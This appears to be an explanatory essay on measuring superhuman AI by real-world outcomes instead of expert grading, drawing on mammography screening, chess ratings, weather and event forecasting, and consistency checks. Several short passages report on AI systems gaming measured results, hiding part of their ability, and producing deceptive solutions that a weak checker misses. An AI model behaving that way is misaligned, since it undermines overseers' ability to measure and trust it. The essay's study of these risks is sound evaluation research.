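# Measuring superhuman AI by real-world results instead of expert judgment

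## What it means to judge an AI system by its results

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out how well it performs a task. Usually, the system answers a set of questions, and skilled people mark the answers or a computer compares them with a key that skilled people wrote. This worked while experts were plainly better than the systems. In a growing number of fields they no longer are, and experts cannot reliably mark work that is beyond their own ability. One proposed remedy is to judge the work by its results instead, such as whether a patient recovers or a program keeps running. The argument for this remedy has seven premises, the first of which is that ability shows in results at all. All seven depend on a few terms that people often use loosely.

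In breast screening, an AI system might read a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and mark a spot as likely cancer. The mark is the system's *output*; in other fields the output might be a program, a forecast or a plan. An *outcome* is what later happens in the world because somebody used the output. Doctors might call the woman back and remove a small tumour, or they might find nothing and leave her with weeks of worry. The *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a clinical outcome as one that describes or reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. The *Clinical outcome* entry from NCATS, another US health agency, adds that the outcome must be a change that results from care. It is harder to establish that care caused a change than that the change happened.

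*Expert judgment* means having skilled people rate an output without knowing the outcome. *Superhuman* means better than the best human experts at a given task, so a system could be superhuman at reading mammograms and still be very bad at telling a patient the diagnosis.

### Three ways to score one scan

The quickest way to score the mark on the mammogram is to ask radiologists whether they agree with it. They can answer the same afternoon, for any scan.

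A biopsy takes longer, but its answer does not come from the image. Doctors remove a little tissue from the marked spot, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Checking the AI against the biopsy result is an example of scoring against a known answer. In some fields, a formal rule can supply the answer without any human reading. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of drug-dose arithmetic, which a preset rule can check. But somebody has to interpret a doctor's note to judge whether it captured what mattered in a visit.

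The slowest way is to follow the woman for two years and see whether a cancer surfaces and how she fares.

In practice these methods overlap. The pathologists who read biopsies are experts too, and they disagree. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of evidence on early growths in the milk ducts, describes a US study in which 115 readers classified 240 breast lesions with 75.3% overall agreement. Doctors also biopsy only what somebody found suspicious, so a mark that radiologists dismiss is never biopsied. And researchers often have no separate test, so they use a panel's reading of the same image as the "correct" answer. Such a study measures agreement with experts, though it appears to check against a known answer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found that none of the main reporting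 guidelines covers whether the label came from anything other than the image.

Judging by biopsy and judging by outcome can also lead to opposite conclusions. Screening finds some cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Judged by biopsy, such a find is a success, although treatment could only harm her.

Two years of follow-up can show whether an AI system read a scan correctly and whether using the system helped patients. A later diagnosis settles the first question even if nobody acted on the AI's mark. Researchers who run the system on old scans can answer only that question. They can check its readings against later diagnoses, but they can't measure an outcome in the strict sense, because that requires somebody to have used the output.

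### Why expert grading breaks down

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim uses chess to show how expert judgment fails once a system outperforms the experts. Manheim reserves "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans, which is a higher bar than most people set. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI played decently but could not compete with grandmasters. Grandmasters could have tracked progress by grading each program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. A decade later every engine played better than the best humans, so a grandmaster who disliked an engine's move was more likely to be wrong than the engine.

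Chess programmers never depended on such grades, since programs can play games and the results rank them. By Manheim's account, engines took about a decade to pull far ahead of the best humans after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Games revealed this growing lead, which grading could not have done, because a grandmaster who loses to both a slightly stronger and a vastly stronger opponent may not be able to tell them apart. Stafford recounts in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that researchers have since used chess engines to judge humans' moves in 125 years of professional tournaments.

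Most work has no direct test of skill like a chess match. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. Because humans labelled the scan "no cancer", the system's correct answer is marked as an error and lowers its score. The answer can be re-marked as correct if somebody checks a year later and finds the tumour, but Manheim doubts that anybody will check. Treatment advice is even harder to verify, because doctors will not prescribe a drug they think unsuitable, so no outcome can prove the recommendation right.

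Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) tested a real version of the scan example in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*. They ran two AI systems over old Norwegian mammograms. They then selected women in whom radiologists eventually found cancer and whose two previous scans an AI system had ranked among the riskiest tenth. On the scans taken four years before diagnosis, one system marked the right spot in 26 of its 43 cases and the other in 27 of its 47. Two radiologists reviewed those early scans, knowing where the cancer would appear. In 89% of the correctly marked cases, they still saw nothing, or nothing specific enough that they would probably have called the woman back.

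That is strong evidence that such cases exist but weak evidence about how common they are, because the study included only women who later had cancer and whom a system had flagged twice. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, looked at cancers diagnosed within two years of a normal screening result. Radiologists reviewed 119 of the original scans and judged that 82 showed nothing to investigate. A third AI system gave 13.4% of those 82 a score of 50 or more out of 100, the same share as among women without cancer, so its high scores did not help identify cancer in that group. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the tool also did poorly in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, locating 3 of 18 such cancers.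 So an AI system that disagrees with radiologists may be detecting signs of cancer that they miss, or it may be wrong, and their ratings can't show which.

Answer keys can fail in the same way, since experts write them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The question or the reference solution was at fault in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the models were wrong in the remaining 19. Some of the grading faults were trivial. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

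In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations and at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had set the problems found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. These physicists could still recognise the correct answer once they had reason to look again, which grandmasters facing a modern chess engine often cannot do.

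Several groups are trying to extend expert judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges that apply standards drawn from experts' reasoning, and measures their success by how well they match the experts' consensus. This makes expert judgment cheaper but doesn't extend it to work that experts can't judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists to rule out wrong answers, which they can often do even when a question spans several fields and they can't name the right answer. Researchers can combine many of these judgments to estimate the system's accuracy without an answer key, provided the specialists are right about their own fields.

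### Measuring a system and training it

The same results can serve to measure an AI system or to train it. A hospital that follows patients for two years to learn how often a system was right is measuring it, as long as the system stays unchanged. If a developer feeds those results back to adjust the system so that it scores higher, that is training. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, offers collections of medical images linked to what happened to each patient. Developers can use them to build a model or to test one.

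Once a score has shaped a system, though, it is no longer independent evidence about that system. Reward models are programs that score outputs without written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* concludes that if their scores select or train a model, the change needs an independent test. Mistakes in the score also do more damage in training than in evaluation. A faulty answer key makes a good system score badly, but Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for the faulty score can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. A system that developers reward for a measured result may also learn to raise the measure without improving anything else.

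### Hard cases

A program that passes its tests has satisfied a formal rule, but it produces an outcome only when people use it and it crashes, loses their data, or keeps working for years. People can also write bad tests. Experts curated SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, to deal with faulty items, but Ansari and colleagues note that later audits still found defects in software benchmarks. Some coding tests have an advantage over an ordinary answer key, which caps scores at 100%. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points to optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where the score can keep rising after the system passes the human baseline.

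When a computer checks a proof, the rule covers everything that correctness requires. The checking program verifies each step against the rules of logic, and it need not be as capable as whoever found the proof. Manheim expects people to notice superhuman mathematics for this reason. His expectation looks sound because Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among those that AI agents have now solved, and OpenAI released a formal proof with the solution. Checking a proof doesn't depend on real-world outcomes, since a theorem is true whether or not anyone uses it. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and decide whether it was worth proving.

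Customer satisfaction is the hardest of these to classify. In medicine, a patient's own report can be a perfectly good outcome, and the FDA recognises patient-reported outcomes alongside clinician reports, observer reports and performance tests. If a treatment was for pain, the patient's report of relief is close to a direct measure of success. But a client who is pleased with an AI-drafted contract has rated an output, with less skill than a lawyer would, and the outcome will come when the other side tries to break the contract. Whether satisfaction counts as an outcome depends on whether it was the purpose of the task. Persuasion raises a related difficulty because, as *Superhuman isn't well specified* points out, changing someone's stated opinion differs from changing what they do. The essay's example is a hypothetical system that beats any human at getting people to donate $5 but does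 worse than humans at getting them to join a monastery.

### Tools for a fair comparison

Suppose a clinic adopts an AI system and misses fewer cancers the following year. The system may have caused the improvement, or the clinic may have seen younger women that year. To tell which, researchers need a *control group* of people who get the usual care over the same period. The two groups also need to be alike. If doctors choose who gets the AI reading, they may choose the difficult cases, and the comparison then mixes the effect of the system with the effect of that choice. Statisticians call this confounding. A *randomised trial* assigns people to groups at random, so in a large trial the groups tend to be similar in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to record.

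*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, MASAI, with nearly 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. The groups' median ages were 53.8 and 53.7, the kind of balance randomisation should produce. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

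With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 cancers against 93, and a gap of eleven could easily be luck. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured figure that shows how much luck could matter. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the Swedish ratio, the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a third in interval cancers to a modest rise. The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and they did, because 1.18 is just inside that limit, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

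The *base rate* is how common a condition is in a group before anyone is tested. In the Norwegian programme, screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and about 2 more appear between screenings. A system that always answered "no cancer" would be right on about 99.2% of scans but useless. Because cancer is so rare, most alarms are false, even from a good system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures from the Swedish trial, in which doctors called back about 22 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support and found cancer in about 6.

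The base rate matters for Manheim's invisible tumour, because Martiniussen and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the scans in the riskiest tenth show no cancer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined 120 scans from women who remained free of breast cancer for up to six years. Two AI systems had each placed all of these scans in the riskiest 5%. In about 70% of them, the systems had marked only specks of calcium. On the day of the scan, a radiologist who sees nothing suspicious at the marked spot cannot tell this kind of false alarm from a cancer detected four years early.

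## The argument that results can replace expert judges

Years of follow-up can settle questions that the radiologist can't. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for relying on consequences when training AI. Developers often reward a system when an expert likes its answer. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because the expert rates the answer before anyone has seen its results. They argue that a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. A health assistant could discover such strategies if its reward came from changes in the user's sleep and resting heart rate. Expert judgment has the same limit when it is used only to grade a system.

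### The seven premises

To get from there to replacing expert judges altogether, a defender has to hold that:

1. Greater ability shows in some observable result. This is false of noughts and crosses, where a superhuman player can do no better than a careful child. It would also be false of a system that hid part of its ability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that passing a test the evaluator can grade shows at most a minimum for how finely a system distinguishes its inputs, never a maximum.
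2. People can recognise a good result without understanding how the system reached it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a large website, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. The premise fails if only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one, or if people disagree about what counts as good.
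3. The result arrives in time to matter. Wei's counterexample is a new diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test. A result comes too late if people have already made the decision it should have informed.
4. There are enough results to separate skill from luck. A system that makes only a handful of decisions will not supply them, especially if chance has a large part in each one.
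5. People can credit the results to the system. They can't if the patient would have recovered anyway, or if the doctor changed the treatment and nobody knows what the original advice would have done.
6. Results stay tied to what people want once developers reward systems for them. This fails wherever it is easier to raise the number than to do the job, as when a hospital improves its recovery rate by turning away the sickest patients.
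7. People can survive the mistakes along the way. Judging advice by its results means letting some bad advice take effect, so the premise is false wherever one failure is beyond repair.

If all seven hold for a task, people can measure a system's ability at it without asking an expert. Whether they hold may vary from task to task.

Wei's five conditions for a task to be easy to check overlap with the premises about recognition, timing and numbers. People must agree on what a good solution is, and checking must take seconds, work on many solutions at once, track their quality closely and let people rank them. Wei believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five. The conditions don't cover credit or survivable mistakes, which become issues when somebody acts on an answer but hardly arise when a computer checks the answer to a puzzle.

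### An adviser nobody can follow

Suppose an adviser makes recommendations for reasons that nobody else can follow. Clients can act on the advice or ignore it, but they can't check the reasoning.

One client asks an adviser for a tip on a small even-money football bet every day. By evening the client can tell, without any expertise, whether the tip was right. If the adviser wins 60 of the first 100 bets, some doubt remains, because random guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. For 120 wins out of 200, the figure is about 0.3%. The bets are too small to affect how the teams play, and the client can afford to lose them. Paying the adviser a share of the winnings is also safe, provided the adviser can't fix matches. The client can also score tips that looked too foolish to follow, because the match is played either way. After a year the client has excellent evidence that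 the adviser is good at this kind of bet, but doesn't know why.

The other client is a government, and the adviser tells it to dam a river and flood an inhabited valley. The benefits and the damage will emerge over decades, and the farmers who get the water may disagree with the families who lose their homes about whether the dam was a success. Nobody will be able to observe the same valley without the dam. If the government rejects the advice, it will never find out whether the advice was good, which is the difficulty Manheim raised about treatments that doctors refuse to prescribe. If it accepts and the advice was bad, it cannot restore the valley. Even a successful dam would be weak evidence of the adviser's skill, since someone tossing a coin would have recommended it half the time.

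The adviser's football betting record would help the government only if advisers who are good at predicting football also tend to be good at choosing sites for dams. A record of advice on small, reversible water projects would be better evidence.

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research group that builds AI tools for reasoning, describes a more realistic case, an AI adviser for business decisions. Developers could train it on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and reward whatever raised long-term returns. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. In a mixed design, the adviser would imitate human choices but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to pick among options that look about equally good. This rules out advice that looks terrible, including any that looks terrible only because people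 don't understand it. A government could use the same mixed design for its dam.

### How many tasks are like the bets

Silver and Sutton think there is "no shortage" of measurable consequences, such as costs, error rates, exam results, sales, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. They also count what people report about their own experience, and they consider someone who eats a cake a better source of evidence about the recipe than an expert who only reads it. They suggest that the system learn from the user's feedback which signals to combine to serve the user's goal. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want, and that some results take time, such as those from trials of a new drug.

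The list strongly supports the premise that ability shows in results, but it supports the other premises much more weakly. For example, anyone can look up the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but it is nearly impossible to work out how much one AI system changed it.

Ought argues that outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for many of the most important tasks, including forecasts over several decades, policy, long-term planning, and research on making AI safe. It expects AI to surpass human ability sooner at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. It proposes judging the process instead, by breaking a long task into short steps that people can check. For example, engineers had no series of earlier launches to go by with the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work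 because they understood its parts and deployment plan. Ought also fears that systems would learn to game measured outcomes. But checking the process doesn't work for the opaque adviser, because nobody can follow its steps.

Manheim accepts results as a measure in competitive games and in driving, where accident counts already show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But Manheim thinks these counts may not show how much safer, because the cars keep to the speed limit and nobody learns whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage. In most other fields, Manheim doubts that anyone has a usable measure of superhuman ability, though developers may still be able to improve systems without one. Manheim's doubts about measurement are therefore compatible with Silver and Sutton's view of training.

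*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* goes further and calls expert judgment irreplaceable. Its first application is AI answers about the news, which its judges rate for neutrality and the quality of cited sources. It has a point about neutrality, because no later event could show that an answer was neutral.

### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find a system's mistakes without experts or outcomes. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win without doing that. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and anyone can point this out before the first match.

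A *consistency check* uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q that must hold between their true answers whenever P holds. A model f passes if Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds whenever P(x₁, x₂, …) does. In the football example, P holds when one event implies the other, and Q holds when the first is no more probable than the second. A single violation proves that the model has made a mistake.

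Checking for contradictions works even on systems far beyond human ability. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the different orientations varied by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's chances from 68% to zero after the move was played, a contradiction even an amateur can spot. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

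Language models had more trouble. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect and then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Current models do much better on some checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's estimate of an event's probability matched the figure implied by its own estimates for each possible explanation. On average, the two figures differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, because two estimates of one quantity can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth, but the gap is still a useful warning. In preliminary experiments, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a very small model to examine GPT-5's solutions. The small model failed to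 detect deceptive solutions when it judged them directly, but a score for how well the solutions fitted together did detect them.

Passing consistency checks proves much less than failing them. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) ran 12,000 consistency tests on each of 21 models that answer questions with probabilities, and the models scored between 56.5 and 83.9. A dummy that ignored the question and gave every option the same probability scored higher than all of them, at 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) had four AI models grade mammograms on radiologists' standard scale. In 56% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, the grade agreed with the model's written reasoning but both were wrong.

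Consistency checks don't rank systems by ability either. Fluri and colleagues found that stronger superhuman chess engines were not necessarily more consistent. A government could catch its adviser in a contradiction by asking about the dam in ten different ways, but ten matching answers would not show that the dam was a good idea.

### A stronger and a weaker version

The strong version of the argument is that results replace expert judges, so nobody has to assess the system's output. In a weaker version, people keep the judges and use results to find out which experts, AI judges or tests to trust.

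In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of AI forecasters and compared the violations with each forecaster's accuracy on questions whose answers were already known. One check required the probability of two events together to equal the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Forecasters that broke this rule less were more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. Another check required the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to one. Its correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on the check tended to be less accurate. Both rules are equally sound as logic, so it took outcomes to show which was the better guide to accuracy.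 The study tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Adjusting a forecaster to satisfy particular checks made it more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

The strong version requires all seven premises to hold for the task. The weak version still requires that ability shows in results people can recognise, and that there are enough results to tell a good judge from a lucky one, but only for a sample of cases. The sample can use old cases, so slow results are less of an obstacle, and only the mistakes in the sample have to be survivable. Assigning credit for the result matters little for predictions such as election forecasts, where the result comes regardless of the forecast, but it matters as much as in the strong version when the judge is rating advice that somebody followed.

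Training rewards remain a danger, because developers may train a system to get high scores from the judge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, accepts AI judges in place of human scoring on two conditions. People must be able to observe the outcomes, and they must have measured how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an attempt, independently of the training rewards.

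The weak version also needs its own premise, that judges who are reliable where results exist are also reliable where they don't. A government could use the history of earlier dams to decide which engineers to believe about the new one. That history is less useful the more the new dam differs from the old ones, and it doesn't help at all if the adviser is right for reasons that even the best engineers would reject.

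## Games, weather, forecasts and laboratory tests: where results come quickly and often

Chess is close to the best case for judging an adviser by results. Two programs can finish a game in minutes, the rules decide who won, and the loser can start again at once. Weather forecasts, predictions about world events and some laboratory tests come close to these conditions. All of these are the fairest places to test the first premise, that greater ability shows in some observable result.

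### Ratings from games

Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2800 and B has 2600. The exponent is −0.5 and A's expected score is 0.76 per game, so A should score about 7.6 points in ten games. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings respond to new results. If K is 10, a score of 9 out of 10 would add 14 points to A's rating and subtract 14 from B's.

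Ratings are calculated from results alone, and a computer can recognise checkmate, so nobody has to judge whether a move was good. Ratings therefore still work when the players are far better than any human. Suppose the best human has a rating of 2800 and two engines have 3500 and 3600. Against the human, the formula predicts 98.3 points out of 100 for the weaker engine and 99.0 for the stronger, a difference too small for an ordinary match to reveal. Against each other, the stronger engine should win by 64 to 36. This is why testers rank engines by having them play one another, and why Manheim's grandmaster learns so little from losing to both.

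Elo ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. If a group of engines played only each other, their ratings could not be compared with human ratings until some games connected the two groups. A single rating per player also cannot capture a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### How to score a probability

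A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may be a good one even if the day stays dry. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring such forecasts by their squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster's Brier score is the average over many days, and lower scores are better.

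Suppose it really does rain on 70% of days like this one. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who claims to be certain of rain will average 0.30, and one who plays safe with 50% will get 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. A simpler rule that uses the plain distance between p and o as the penalty is not strictly proper. On these days, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

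For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists extend the Brier score into the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. In effect, it scores the forecast at every possible threshold, such as above 15 degrees or above 16, and adds up the results. Weather centres usually produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points or with random variations. The CRPS of an ensemble is the average distance between its members and the actual value, minus half the average distance between the members. If three members predict 19, 21 and 23 degrees and the actual temperature is 20, the score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. Three members that all predicted 23 would get a worse score of 3 degrees.

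A model can have a poor CRPS because it is bad at telling wet days from dry ones, or because it tells them apart well but consistently overstates the chance of rain, which a simple correction can fix. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts over Africa, splits the score into these parts and compares AI and physics-based models after recalibrating both.

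### Weather models against the weather

Traditional weather models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. It put an AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. ECMWF found both AI versions more skilful than their physics-based counterparts for most measurements at the surface and higher up. Its scorecard shows gains of up to 25% for the ensemble, but also worse temperature forecasts about 16 kilometres up.

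In the most detailed recent test, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) trained a version of Google DeepMind's latest model on data up to the end of 2023 and scored it on all of 2024. They used two forecasts a day, or about 730 in all, each an ensemble of 64 members covering 15 days. They checked temperatures near the ground against readings from about 250 airport weather stations that they had kept out of the training data. At short range, the model's CRPS was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and up to 30% lower than that of DeepMind's previous model. Neighbouring stations and successive days have similar weather, so the readings provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests, though still a great many.

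Higher in the atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 improved on the previous model by about 5%, which means forecasts can extend roughly six hours further with the same accuracy. This gain came little more than a year after the previous model, whereas weather forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade. The team also ran a live comparison with ECMWF's AI ensemble for six weeks in the summer of 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better in the upper atmosphere over the first week of each forecast, though Rasp and colleagues caution that six weeks is too short to conclude much from the smaller differences.

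No meteorologist had to judge whether these forecasts looked sensible, but people still had to decide what to count as the weather that occurred. For rain, that choice greatly affects the results. The new model's error was up to 60% lower than its rivals' when measured against satellite estimates, up to 30% lower against American ground radar and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. The satellite comparison is the least independent because the developers also used those estimates in training. ECMWF had a similar problem when it compared its AI ensemble with its physics-based one. At short range, the AI ensemble could appear worse when ECMWF checked both against its own reconstruction of the atmosphere, which comes from the physics-based system. The gap disappeared when it checked them against weather stations and balloons.

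Physics-based models are still more accurate in some comparisons. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles on wind speed ten metres above the ground, using station observations, and found the raw physics-based forecasts substantially better at every range. A model with a good record can also become less accurate when conditions change. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests with an updated physics-based system, the first version of AIFS made temperature errors up to 20% larger, although the AI model was unchanged. The second version, which ECMWF trained partly on the new data, largely removed the problem, and its errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's.

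Hurricanes allow a direct comparison with human experts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study many models and then issue their own prediction of where a storm will go. In 2025 they made 240 such forecasts for the Atlantic, with average errors that grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, express accuracy as skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a very simple baseline:

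skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, so measuring forecasts against it keeps a season of unusually predictable storms from inflating everyone's scores. The official forecasts reached 72% skill at two days and outperformed most models. DeepMind's ensemble average was slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. According to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), a report from the Miami television station Local 10, DeepMind's track forecasts for the new season were more accurate than the official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific by September 2026.

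Even here, the measurement involves some human judgment. The centre scores forecasts against a "best track", which its specialists draw after the storm and deliberately smooth. Cangialosi and colleagues note that this track may place a strong hurricane 5 to 10 miles from its known position. That is large relative to a 20-mile error, although every forecaster is scored against the same track.

A good result on one measure may also be a poor guide to results on another. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the AI model had essentially no skill at predicting how strong the storms would become.

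### Questions about future events

Forecasters can also put probabilities on elections, wars, share prices or company announcements. The human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test whose questions have no answers yet when the systems respond. Epoch AI points out that the answers therefore can't be in any system's training data. Software generates some questions from databases, such as whether a share price will rise. The others come from prediction markets and similar sites.

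*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the best AI systems' Brier scores were 0.017 worse than the superforecasters'. That gap equaled about a year of progress, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had scored 0.117 and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The institute projected that AI would draw level in November 2026, but in July its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind 41% of the time.

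Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. As recently as April, superforecasters led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). On this scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but its main objection is strong. The company complains in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The latest AI systems have not answered any of the questions used in that exercise, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set of questions was and adjust the scores. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters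 for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A program that only copied the price would have outscored most of these forecasters. A high rank on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict events for itself.

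The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by asking professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time, and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. In four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.0 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

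*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference that was nowhere near significant. If questions vary as much as they did in the spring, narrowing the interval to ±0.26 would take around 19,000 of them. Individual results still somewhat favour the professionals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have won or nearly won other competitions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in late August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville works with a company that enters one of the competing bots, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not match the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting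 questions. The Metaculus team comparison supports the claim that AI equals top human performance much better than the claim that AI beats it.

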